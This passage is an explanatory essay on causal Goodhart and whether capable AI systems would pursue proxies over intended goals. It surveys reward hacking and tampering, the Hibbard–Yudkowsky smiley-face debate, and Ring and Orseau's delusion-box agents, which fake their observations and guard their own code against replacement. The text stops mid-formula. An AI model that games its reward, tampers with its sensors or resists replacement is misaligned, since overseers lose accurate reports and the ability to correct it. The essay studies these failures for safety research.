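# Whether capable AI systems would find causally robust levers on their goals

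## The question, and two ways of acting on the wrong variable

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can fail at a goal by acting on something that is only correlated with it. A tutoring program can raise test scores without teaching anything, and a cleaning robot can cover its dirt sensor instead of cleaning. Since 2001, researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with how AI systems could cause serious harm, have disagreed about whether greater capability prevents this kind of failure. Some think the system mistakes a sign of success for a cause of it, and would stop if it understood the world better or could run experiments. Others reply that a system can understand the causes fully and still act on the sign, because its makers trained or built it to raise that sign. On that view, greater capability makes the failure worse. The disagreement matters to the argument that advanced AI could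 cause a catastrophe, because that argument concerns systems capable enough to tell a covered sensor from a clean floor.

### Goals, measures and rewards

The *intended goal* is what the designers or users of a system want to bring about. It is often slow to appear or hard to check, so people use a *proxy*, or *measure*, in its place. This is a quantity that correlates with the goal, such as a score, a rating or a sensor reading. For example, a school that wants its pupils to learn uses exam marks. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, write the goal and the measure as functions on states of the world. G(s) is the value of state s to the designer, and M(s) is the value of the measure in that state. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds the symbol ξ for the discrepancy between them. The discrepancy can be harmless. In the case the paper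 calls benign, the measure loses its correlation with the goal at high values, but the goal still rises as the measure rises. In the strong case, the goal falls to its minimum.

For many AI systems, the proxy comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a *reward*, a number that scores how well it did, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the system actually gets.

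*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designers did not want. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a simulated claw that human supervisors rewarded for grabbing a ball. It learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it appeared to be holding the ball. *Reward tampering* is a narrower term for changing the process that produces the reward, or its inputs, instead of doing the task. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain sequences of moves. Everitt and colleagues point out that a capable player could use this bug to set the score directly.

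### Observing a value and setting it

Low air pressure makes a barometer fall and also brings storms. Someone who sees the needle drop does well to expect a storm, while someone who pushes the needle down with a finger has learned nothing about the weather. Pushing the needle is an *intervention*: setting a variable by acting on it, as opposed to observing the value it takes by itself. The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks the difference with a "do" operator, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains with this same instrument. Let X be the reading and Y the storm. Then

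P(Y | X = x) ≠ P(Y), but P(Y | do(X = x)) = P(Y).

Seeing a barometer's reading changes the probability we should assign to a storm, but setting the reading by hand does not. In a causal graph, arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Intervening to set a variable deletes every arrow pointing into it and keeps all the others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The knob and the gas connection determine the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. If somebody pours in kerosene and lights it with a match, the flame no longer depends on the knob. The new flame changes how the meat cooks, but it can't serve as a lever on the gas level, because changes pass only from causes to their effects.

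Levers also differ in how many other conditions they depend on. The flame cooks the meat as long as there is meat on the grill. For turning the knob to cook the meat, the gas must also be connected and the igniter pressed. A *robust lever* is a variable that someone can act on to change the target in many different circumstances, so the flame is more robust than the knob.

*Causal Goodhart* happens when someone raises a proxy in a way that does not raise the goal, because the two are correlated but the proxy does not cause the goal. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four kinds of such collapse, including this one. Their plainest example is a teacher who changes the grades. Learning normally raises grades, but changing the grades does not make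 students learn more. The same problem can arise when the proxy and the goal share a common cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model, a network trained to predict human ratings, might then treat length as a sign of quality, and a chatbot trained to score well on it would write longer answers that are no better.

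The simplest graph of the problem has three variables, which are an action, a goal and a measure. The action can change the goal, which in turn changes the measure, or it can change the measure directly. Somebody who sees only the measure cannot tell which of these happened. The waiting list for planned hospital care in England's National Health Service is an example. Watson and Fisher (2025), in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, found that in May 2025 hospitals completed 86 patient "pathways" for every 100 new referrals, yet the list shrank. It shrank because other pathways were removed without being reported as completed, about 245,000 a month on average over two years. Some of these removals surely made the list a better measure, by striking out duplicates or patients who had already had their operation, but public data do not show how many. Smyth (2026), in *NHS*, a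 minister's written answer to Parliament, put completed pathways at 18.6 million of the 21.8 million removals in 2025/26, though "completed" there can include a decision not to treat.

### Whose mistake, and whose goal

Two quite different failures can send a system down the direct route. In a *capability failure*, the system pursues the intended goal but is wrong about what causes it. The faulty knowledge is the system's own, and the goal in play is the one the designer had in mind. In a *targeting failure*, the system is right about the causes but pursues the proxy instead of the intended goal. If anyone has misjudged the causes here, it is the designer, who picked the measure without noticing the direct route. (The designer may also have noticed it and had nothing better to measure.)

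The term "causal Goodhart" covers both cases. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the effect does not require an incorrect understanding of the relationships, and they later list mistaken or missing understanding among the possible reasons for it. Both statements are correct because the term refers to any such break in the causal graph, regardless of who caused it or why.

*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) gives a very clear example of a capability failure. A simulated dog must decide whether to wear a coat on its walk. It earns 8 points for going without a coat in sunshine and 4 for wearing one in rain, and it loses 8 for either mismatch. High air pressure usually brings sun. The dog cannot see the pressure, but it can see a barometer and can press a button that forces the reading to "high". Ashton trained two standard learning algorithms, DQN and A2C,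 on the problem ten times each. In all ten runs, DQN learned to press the button when the reading was low and to go out without a coat once it was high. A2C learned in all ten runs to wait for a high reading that it had not forced. It averaged 4.15 points, compared with 2.05 for DQN.

Both algorithms received the same reward, which depended on the real weather, so the dog's goal was not at fault. Ashton tentatively attributes DQN's button-pressing to the way it learns from a store of past experience. That store does not record whether the dog had just pressed the button, so genuine readings get mixed with forced ones. When Ashton let the algorithm see the pressure itself, DQN stopped pressing the button in every run. DQN had already learned to play Atari games well, but skill at that kind of task had not brought causal understanding. Ashton contrasts the result with most published AI failures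 of the time, in which the system maximised the programmer's metric at the expense of the programmer's aim.

### The clinic

An invented case puts the two failures side by side. A clinic hands its work to an AI system for ten hours. An hour of treatment adds 1 to the patients' health and 1 to the recorded health score. An hour of editing records adds 3 to the score and nothing to health. If the system treats for t hours and edits for the rest, then

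health = t, and score = t + 3(10 − t) = 30 − 2t.

As long as treatment is the only thing anyone does, score and health rise together. Once editing is also possible, each hour spent on treatment instead of editing leaves the score two points lower than it could have been.

Agent A wants health, in the limited sense that it ranks its plans by the health it expects from them. But it believes that the score causes health, so it expects each hour of editing to add three points of health, and it edits for all ten hours. Agent B wants the score but does not know that it can edit records, so it spends all ten hours on treatment.

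Each agent now edits one record and re-examines the patient. Both see that the score has gone up and the patient is no better. Agent A gives up its belief about the score and turns to treatment, while Agent B starts editing records because it has found that an edit is worth three times as much to it as treatment.

| | First ten hours | Next ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A (wants health) | edits: score 30, health 0 | treats: score 10, health 10 |
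| Agent B (wants the score) | treats: score 10, health 10 | edits: score 30, health 0 |

The two agents differ in how they respond to learning something true, since the same discovery improves A's conduct and ruins B's. An inspector who looked at the patients after the first ten hours would have kept B and dismissed A. One who only added up the totals after twenty hours would find the two agents identical, at 40 points of score and 10 of health. B can still be managed, because if audits cut the gain from editing to below one point an hour, it would go back to treating patients. Its goal would be unchanged, though, and it would treat them only until it found another easy way to raise the score.

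Ngo and colleagues make the general argument by considering a system that plans with two separate parts. One is a *world model*, an internal representation of how its surroundings work, which the system uses to predict what its actions will do. The other scores the predicted outcomes. A better world model should make the system more competent in unfamiliar situations, but if the scoring is systematically off, it can make matters worse because the system plans more competently towards the wrong thing. This argument is about a design, so it doesn't show how often training produces an agent like B.

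People in B's position behave much like B. In 2009 New Zealand's government required hospitals to admit, discharge or transfer 95% of emergency patients within six hours. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, followed four hospitals through 2012. Care improved in the first eighteen months. After that, staff increasingly used "clock-stopping" and similar practices, recording patients as gone who were still in the department or moving them to short-stay units where the target did not apply. Nobody independent checked the times. Gaming grew as hospitals opened more short-stay space, which gave them more ways to do it. At one hospital, 24% of emergency patients in 2012 had a recorded stay of under fifteen minutes.

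No one there believed that taking a patient off the screen would treat them, and one staff member called the practice unsafe. Two details complicate the parallel. The hospital with the least room for moving patients was among those that gamed the most, because its managers pressed hardest. At another hospital, where the pressure was weaker, some clinicians who could have stopped the clock objected to doing so. They had the same knowledge as their colleagues elsewhere but different priorities.

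### The two positions

Those who see acting on a proxy as a mistake about causes treat it as a familiar kind of incompetence. A system that edits patients' charts to try to cure them will keep getting evidence that they are still ill. To do well across many circumstances, it has to learn which variables still affect the outcome when it acts on them, and a system powerful enough to be dangerous would have to be very good at this. This view assumes that the system's target is the intended goal, or something close enough that feedback from the world corrects the difference. It does not assume that the system is kind. The view would gain support if errors like the dog's disappeared as world models improved, and especially if systems that discovered a way to change the measure directly did not use it.

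Those who see a problem of targets hold that knowledge serves whatever goal a system already has. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* grants that current systems learn early, from human text, what words like "honesty" mean, but notes that a system could know this without being motivated by it. Everitt and colleagues expect tampering to become more common as systems grow more capable, unless designers remove the incentive. The position requires only that better knowledge would not turn B into A, not that training always produces an agent like B. Evidence for it would be a system that understands the request, can carry it out, and takes the direct route anyway, more often as it learns of more such routes. Recent reports of cheating on hard tasks, as in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, are evidence of this kind if the systems could have done the work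 honestly.

That "if" is hard to establish. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which studies systems that learn one goal in training and show another afterwards, counts a failure as a failure of goals only when the system has the capabilities the intended goal requires and its behaviour fits some other goal. *What is the alignment problem?* sets the same condition and explains why it is difficult to meet. A customer-service agent who doesn't answer a question may not know the answer, or may have orders not to give it, and the caller can't tell which. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adds that in real settings a wrong goal may lead to incompetent behaviour, so failures of goals and failures of capability can look alike.

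Some errors may fit neither description. Anthropic researchers split the mistakes of leading reasoning models into a systematic part and an incoherent part that follows no consistent aim, and found that the incoherent part increasingly dominates as tasks get harder and reasoning gets longer. This is evidence against treating every failure as the skilled pursuit of a proxy. It helps less in deciding between A and B, because a firmly held false belief also produces systematic errors. Agent A, for example, edited records every time in its first ten hours.

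## 2001 to 2014: could a superintelligence mistake smiles for happiness?

The dispute began with Bill Hibbard's plan for making machines that love people. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years, and far more intelligent ones soon after that. He did not think that laws like Isaac Asimov's rules for robots could control them, because laws are ambiguous and a superintelligence might search them for loopholes. *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) proposed building values into the machines instead. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the trained recogniser into more intelligent machines, which would get positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement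 when they were not.

People's happiness is the intended goal here, and their expressions are the proxy. Hibbard saw some of the danger. He warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number such as average human happiness, because that might reward behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people, which would raise the average without making anyone happier. He also wanted machines to learn to predict people's future happiness, health and wealth, and to treat those predictions as values.

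### Mannequins and babies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the plan would be fatal. On 29 May 2003 he wrote to SL4, a mailing list about advanced technology, that a machine with this goal could satisfy it with a drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins. The plan would seem to work as long as the machine could not replace people with mannequins, or expected to lose the fight if it tried.

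Hibbard answered the next day that such a machine would not be intelligent. He defined intelligence as having a model of the world that predicts the long-term effects of behaviour, which a system that pursues only immediate rewards lacks. He argued that an intelligent machine would learn that happiness goes with family life, food, shelter, freedom and friends, and would promote those. Babies, he said, begin with simple values about warmth, milk and smiles, which grow into a richer love as they learn more about their mothers. He also said that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but that his model of the world had never led him to consider replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

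That last example undermines his argument. Hibbard knew that a tape recorder could reproduce his wife's voice, but he had no use for one because he cared about her. If he had cared only about the sound, the same knowledge would have given him a reason to use the recorder. The baby is a better example because it suggests that a learner can start with crude rewards and end up caring about what lies behind them. But Hibbard did not explain why this happens in babies, so it is hard to say whether it would happen in a machine.

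The two men also gave the recogniser different roles. Yudkowsky imagined a machine that makes plans to raise the recogniser's output. In Hibbard's example of the baby, the rewards shape a mind whose eventual values may be quite different from them.

### The tank detector

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He used Hibbard's plan as an example of technical failure, in which code runs exactly as written but does not do what its programmers think it does. He illustrated the problem with a story about the US Army, which he told at more length in his essay *Magical Categories* (2008). In the story, researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It then sorted another 100 photographs without a mistake, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than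 chance. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and all the forest photographs on sunny ones, so the network had learned to detect the weather. Yudkowsky never found an original source for the story and warned that it might not be true.

He then asked whether a network trained on smiling human faces would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class. If it did, a superintelligence with that network hard-wired into it might cover the galaxy in molecular smiley faces.

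On 5 June 2006 Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using the army's kind of network. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human being, and that tiny smiley faces would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by assuming a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a smiley face from a human one. He also asked whether Yudkowsky was predicting a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness, which are close to what the previous section called a capability failure and a targeting failure.

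### Telling two things apart, and classing one of them as good

Yudkowsky replied on 12 June that he meant a failure of friendliness. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a smiling person. Any computer could do that by comparing the pixels in the two images. Classing one of them as a good example is a different task, because an image is a good example only relative to some rule, and the machine has to get that rule from somewhere.

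A learner cannot infer the intended rule from training examples alone. Yudkowsky's essay illustrates this by counting the possible rules. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A rule for "smile" gives each image one of two labels, which makes 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. Each labelled image rules out half of those that remain. A learner with no preference among rules would therefore need a label for every possible image before it could settle on one. Real learners need far fewer examples because they favour some rules over others, which is called inductive bias. That bias may not favour the rule the programmers intended.

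Suppose the machine has seen three smiles labelled positive, and some frowns, cats, boats and cars labelled negative. Later it meets a fourth smile and two molecular smiley faces. One rule counts only the fourth smile as positive and another counts all three, but both fit every label the machine has received. Yudkowsky also reversed the tank story. A programmer who wanted to detect cloudy days could use the same photographs with the same labels, and be dismayed to find that the network had learned to detect tanks instead.

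Hibbard might have expected people to correct the machine when it went wrong, but Yudkowsky had explained in an earlier message why they would not get the chance. A young machine cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody labels one as a mistake. By the time it can make them, it can make enough to outweigh its programmers' frowns. And because the machine is its code, it would not review that code and report it as faulty.

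The essay ends with a harder case, in which Hibbard succeeds completely and the machine's idea of a smile covers every human smile and nothing else. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is powerful enough, it can fix people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them. The table compares three rules that a machine might have learned from the same examples.

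| Case | "A happy person" | "A smiling human face" | "A smile shape" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy person smiling (in training) | positive | positive | positive |
| Unhappy person frowning (in training) | negative | negative | negative |
| Unhappy person with face fixed in a smile | negative | positive | positive |
| Molecular smiley face | negative | negative | positive |

Better face recognition eliminates the third rule but not the second, because a machine that follows the second rule already identifies human faces correctly. The second rule is a case of causal Goodhart, because happiness causes smiles but fixing a smile in place does not make a person happy.

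Many rules can fit the same examples, so examples alone do not guarantee that a learner will find the right one. But the number of possible rules does not determine how likely a particular learner is to pick a wrong one. Many wrong rules also fit any set of cat pictures, yet learners can still learn to recognise cats. Yudkowsky wrote that the outcome depends on how the machine performs induction, and neither he nor Hibbard could examine this in a superintelligence because none existed.

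He also claimed that a neural network the size of a planet would have failed on the tanks too. That is true of a larger network trained only on the photographs. A machine that also had information about armies could infer that this one wanted to find tanks. But that inference would be a belief about the programmers, and Hibbard's 2001 plan could not use it, because the recogniser was to be finished before the intelligent machine existed. Evidence can correct a recogniser that a machine uses to form beliefs, but if engineers hard-wire the recogniser as the machine's values, the machine can discover that it differs from what they meant and still have no reason to change it.

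### Human consensus

Hibbard had already given up hard-wiring by then. In 2004 he proposed two sets of learning processes. The first would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, reinforced by people's agreement. The second would learn how to behave, reinforced by happiness as the first set recognised it. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. He wrote that the machine could make molecular speakers that chirped their approval instead of smiley faces.

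Hibbard answered on 15 June 2006 that people agree very widely about what counts as a human being, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as they do if it were reinforced for agreeing with them. He accepted Yudkowsky's suggestion that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than "recognize". He also complained that Yudkowsky kept attacking particular algorithms, when reinforcement learning is a general way of stating a problem that many algorithms could solve. Yudkowsky complained that Hibbard could always appeal to some other, undescribed algorithm. Both complaints were fair, and together they left little that either man could test.

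Hibbard probably had the better of the argument about speakers and smiley faces. A machine that really classified things as people do would not mistake a speaker for a person. But it could still frighten, drug or trick real people into agreeing with it, or kill the unhappy ones. Hibbard's own list of requirements shows that he knew this. It asks for a machine that recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human does, and then adds that the machine must count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it has no motive to kill unhappy people. A machine whose accuracy was enough to make it safe would not need the second requirement. (Hibbard later worked out a more formal proposal, in which an agent's goals refer to its learned model of the world.)

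Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, came close to separating the two questions in a comment on *Magical Categories*. He agreed that happy faces were too shallow a goal. But he argued that a superintelligence must be able to form deep and reliable abstractions, so it would not confuse smiling faces with happy people. It might still turn the world into happy faces if that was its goal, but not by accident.

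Yudkowsky replied that there is no single deep abstraction to find. An apple is a red thing, a product of evolution and an economic resource, and a machine could understand all three without knowing which one its programmers had in mind. He added that Legg's point counted against Hibbard's plan, because a machine reinforced by smiling faces will keep pursuing them even if it knows that they differ from happiness. Such a machine is like Agent B in the clinic, who wants a high score and knows that the score is not health.

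### Too confused to become powerful

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College in New York State, renewed Hibbard's objection in a broader form. He argued that if a machine cannot distinguish maximising human pleasure from putting everyone on a dopamine drip, it will make similar mistakes about other subtle matters, including which actions would destroy its own circuits. He concluded that such a machine would never become powerful enough to threaten anyone.

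Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, replied in 2013 that a machine could understand human values accurately without acting on them. He objected to the remedy of programming the machine to do what people mean, because programmers have to write the first version of its goals when neither they nor the machine fully understand human values. In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, he added that a machine could be able to design better AI systems before it could understand human values. The later machine would understand them, but it would inherit the earlier one's goals and have no reason to replace them.

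One commenter there thought Bensinger was assuming that a machine's goals are separate from everything else it learns. If they weren't, the commenter argued, its understanding of morality would improve along with the rest of its knowledge, and so would its conduct. Bensinger answered that changing goals are harder to predict than stable ones, and that nobody had a test that would reward only changes for the better. This reply doesn't show that the separation is unavoidable. His point about timing also depends on goals coming before understanding. Participants in a 2023 debate about language models, which learn what people mean early in their training, questioned that assumption.

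### The doctrine of logical infallibility

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) tried to show that a powerful machine that did not care would be incoherent. One of his examples came from Luke Muehlhauser of Yudkowsky's organisation, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Muehlhauser had suggested that a superintelligence programmed to maximise human happiness might rewire people's brains so that they were happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore asked why anyone should think this intelligent in a machine when we would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed it.

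Loosemore traced such scenarios to a class of designs he called Canonical Logical AI. Such a machine stores its knowledge and goals as explicit statements, reasons from them by logical rules, and chooses the actions with the highest expected utility, a number that measures how much it prefers the outcomes. Loosemore thought that people who wrote about these machines also gave them a "doctrine of logical infallibility", under which no evidence can make the machine doubt its reasoning once it has reached a conclusion. Yet any intelligent machine would know that its abstract terms are vague, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it cuts its searches short for lack of time. The doctrine would therefore require it to act as though it were infallible while believing that it was not.

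Loosemore then imagined the programmers explaining to the machine that its reasoning can fail, and that a design error has led it to act against their intentions. He wrote that the scenario works only if the machine answers "I don't care."

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, denied that Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser held the doctrine. The commenter argued that Yudkowsky's machine takes the protests into account and updates its beliefs, and that it does not act as it does because it is certain of its conclusions. Loosemore responded that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, whose work he had also criticised, had readily agreed in person that the doctrine was implicit in the designs they were all discussing.

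Loosemore's diagnosis is that the machine thinks itself infallible, but the answer he wrote for it, "I don't care," does not fit, because a machine that thought itself infallible would say "You are wrong." A machine that gives Loosemore's answer may accept everything the programmers have said, including that they made a mistake when they built it. That mistake explains how the machine got its goal, but it is not evidence that jars will fail to produce what the machine counts as happiness.

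Loosemore's argument works much better for a machine that has to interpret a goal written as a sentence, such as "maximise human happiness". Its choice of jars then depends on what it concludes the sentence means. That conclusion can be wrong, and the people who wrote the sentence are best placed to correct it. Refusing to listen to them would be a failure of reasoning, provided the machine is trying to find out what they meant.

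The same difference explains a disagreement about "checking code", a part of the program that would compare the machine's goals with the programmers' stated intentions. Yudkowsky had called this a very good idea but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains to do so. Loosemore asked why it would rewire them before asking them, when its instructions were to ask first. Neither had said which kind of program he meant. Loosemore was right that efficiency does not justify skipping the check if the machine must complete it before acting. But if the machine is built to maximise the programmers' approval, rewiring could produce more of it, as Yudkowsky warned.

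### "Make us smile"

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name *perverse instantiation* to the general pattern in which a machine achieves the goal its programmers gave it in a way that violates their intentions. If the goal is "Make us smile", the machine paralyses people's facial muscles into constant beaming smiles. Katja Grace's reading-group guide *Superintelligence 12* explains that the machine acts on the muscles or on brain chemistry, bypassing the things in the world that usually make people happy.

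Hibbard's charge of contradiction does not apply to this example, because the faces are human and the smiles are real. The machine also understands causes well, since it has found a very dependable way to produce smiles. Acting on the muscles is a robust lever on the proxy but not on the intended goal. The example assumes a machine that treats three words as a complete specification. A machine that treated them as a request from people with other wishes would not paralyse anyone, and Bostrom's example gives no reason to expect the first kind of machine over the second.

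### Three kinds of machine

Much of the disagreement came from imagining different machines. Bensinger imagined one that maximises a utility function, a rule written by programmers that gives every outcome a score. His conclusion is hard to avoid for such a machine. If people in jars score higher than people in gardens, learning that people hate jars only helps the machine prepare for their resistance. But as Loosemore pointed out, nobody had built a general intelligence of this kind, so there was no evidence of how one would behave.

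Hibbard's machines learn their goals by reinforcement, and Yudkowsky's smiley-face argument also concerns learned goals, as he made clear when he restated it in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). Programmers show a learning algorithm happy, smiling people labelled as high in value, and everything goes well until the machine can make molecular smiley faces. He concluded that cognitive power does not by itself prevent the machine from making them. His arguments support that claim, but they don't show that the outcome is likely. Its likelihood depends on what goals a particular kind of training produces, which has to be determined by experiment.

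Loosemore preferred a third design, which he called swarm relaxation. Many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy a large number of weak constraints as well as they can. The machine's values would be spread across the whole system, and a plan that left everyone screaming in protest would violate thousands of constraints at once. He noted that the world's roughly seven billion people were already systems of this kind. Their existence is a serious reason to doubt that every intelligent machine must maximize a single number, but some people have done terrible things with power, so the design doesn't guarantee safety.

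A network of simple elements can still pursue proxies even if it has no written goals. The simulated claw that learned to hover in front of the camera was controlled by a neural network, and it learned to hover because hovering earned its reward. Loosemore could answer that a single reward is the opposite of many weak constraints. But a machine still has to acquire its constraints, and if it learns them from people's approval, many of them may favour whatever looks good to the people watching.

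## 2011 to 2021: goals defined over sensor readings and goals defined over the world

Hibbard and Yudkowsky had argued about machines that neither could describe exactly. In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, mathematically described four machines, all ideal learners and planners, and gave each an easy way to fool itself. They argued that three of the four would use it. Hibbard responded the same year with a design that would gain nothing from fooling itself.

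### The delusion box

The four agents are variants of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that the AI researcher Marcus Hutter devised. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives each a starting probability, and discards those that its experience contradicts. No real computer could run it, but it suggests what an agent would do if nothing limited its ability to learn. The four variants differ only in how far ahead they look and in their utility function, which scores each history of actions and observations.

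The delusion box sits between the world and the agent's senses. It applies a function to each observation from the world and passes the result to the agent. At first the function changes nothing, but the agent can rewrite the function as part of any action, so it can make the box show whatever it likes. Ring and Orseau meant the box to stand for any control a real agent has over its own inputs, such as the ability to reprogram the hardware that delivers its reward.

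The *reinforcement-learning agent* receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and its utility is that reward. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Suppose it believes with probability p that there is a box, and expects an average reward of r if there is one and it leaves it alone. Using the box is then worth at least p per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most pr + (1 − p), because even in a world without a box the agent cannot get more than 1. It will therefore start using the box, at the latest, when

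p > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that earns half the maximum reward by honest work will switch by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, and exploring the world will make it more confident.

The *goal-seeking agent* gets a utility of 1 the first time its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. If the real task takes ten steps and three faked observations would look like success, this agent will use the box whenever p exceeds 1/128. The *prediction-seeking agent* gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. The real world will sometimes surprise it, so it programs the box to output something perfectly predictable.

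The *knowledge-seeking agent* tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. Its utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the total starting probability of the worlds that still fit its history h. A faked observation cannot rule out any of the worlds that might lie behind the box, so the agent only loses information by using it. Ring and Orseau concluded that only this agent behaves as its designers would hope.

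This agent's utility also depends only on what it has done and observed, so being scored on observations does not by itself make an agent use the box. The box can supply rewards, signs of success and predictable patterns, but not information about the outside world. The result has limited use, since an agent that wants only information will not clean a floor unless it expects to learn something. Ring and Orseau's case for this agent is also slightly weaker than their case against the others. They argued that a version that already knows its environment would not use the box consistently, and they expected the learning version to behave the same way.

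Some agents that use the box could still be dangerous. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents can no longer see the real world, because the box must replace their observations, but the reinforcement-learning agent only has to overwrite its reward and can keep observing everything else. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment rewrite the agent's code. They considered a simple case in which the only danger to a reinforcement-learning agent is being replaced by a program that sets the reward to zero. An ideal agent with a delusion box then acts exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. The goal-seeking agent might also seek safety before using the box, by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

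All of these are targeting failures. The agents know what the box is, and the first formula shows that they use it because they know this.

### Utility over the world model

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012), submitted in September 2011, proposed a solution that would work for more than one special aim. Hibbard had said in 2003 that he would never replace his wife with a tape recording, but he had not explained what would give a machine the same attitude. The paper offered an explanation, using his dogs as an example. They were out of sight as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged that they were reasonably happy. He based that judgement on his mental model of the dogs, not on anything he could see or hear, so a recording of contented dogs would not have satisfied him.

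In simple notation, an agent with a goal defined over its observations has the utility function

u(h) = g(o₁, o₂, …, oₜ),

where the o's are the observations in its history h. Hibbard's agent works in two steps. It first finds the world model q that best explains its history. It then considers each possible course of hidden events z in that model, and weights the value of each by its probability:

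u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · U(h, z), summed over all z.

Suppose a cleaning robot thinks there is a 30% chance that the floor is already clean. It covers its dirt sensor, which then reads "clean". This guarantees a score of 1 if the robot's utility depends on the reading, but gains it nothing if its utility depends on the floor. Its history contains the action as well as the reading, so it can use its model to infer that a covered sensor would read "clean" whether or not the floor was. Its estimate that the floor is clean therefore stays at 30%. This is the barometer equation from the first section, with the sensor as the needle. The inference requires a history that includes actions, whereas the stored experience of Ashton's simulated dog left out its button presses.

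So far the robot has no reason to cover its sensor or to keep it working. Hibbard's main example gives an agent a reason to keep its sensor working. Its world has three switches, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is set by a fixed rule from the old r and v, but 1% of the time it takes the opposite value. The agent sees s and v but never r, and it scores 1 whenever it guesses r correctly. It can also replace what it sees with values it chooses.

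While the agent leaves its observations unaltered, it can work out r from the earlier values of s. If it alters them, it must extrapolate, and it will miss the occasional exceptions. After 70 steps, at least one exception is more likely than not to have occurred. The agent's expected score drifts towards one half, the score for random guessing. Hibbard proved that once the agent has learned the right model, it will not alter its observations.

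He acknowledged that he had shown only that particular agents do not delude themselves, and that the result did not cover any broad class of agents. He also acknowledged that in a world without chance events, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe anything, so it would lose its reason to protect its senses.

An agent that covers its sensor and one that doesn't can both have accurate causal knowledge, but they use it in opposite ways. People who see proxy-chasing as a mistake about causes would expect a better model to protect against it. It does for Hibbard's agent, but that is because a designer has already made the state of the floor the agent's goal.

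Hibbard had to assume this last step. The designer writes the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the function cannot refer directly to a part of the model. Instead, the designer writes a specification that the agent later matches to something in the model. In the example, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", which picks out r. A realistic utility function might give 1 when a certain John Smith is healthy, with photographs and descriptions to identify him. Hibbard acknowledged that such a specification might match nothing in the model, or several things.

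### Finding the routes to tampering

In work published in 2019 and revised in 2021, Everitt, Hutter, Kumar and Krakovna gave designers a way to check for such problems on paper. They used *causal influence diagrams*, which are causal graphs with square nodes for an agent's decisions and diamond nodes for the quantities it tries to maximise. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent knows when it decides.

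Everitt and colleagues look for paths along the arrows. An agent can affect only what lies downstream of its actions, and it has a reason to affect something only if its reward lies further downstream. Tampering can therefore serve the agent's objective when a path runs from an action, through the thing tampered with, to a reward. But if every path from that thing to the reward passes through the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only reason to affect it is to make it more informative.

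Their running example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds and no rocks. The reward at each step is

reward = D × (diamonds in the goal area) + K × (rocks in the goal area),

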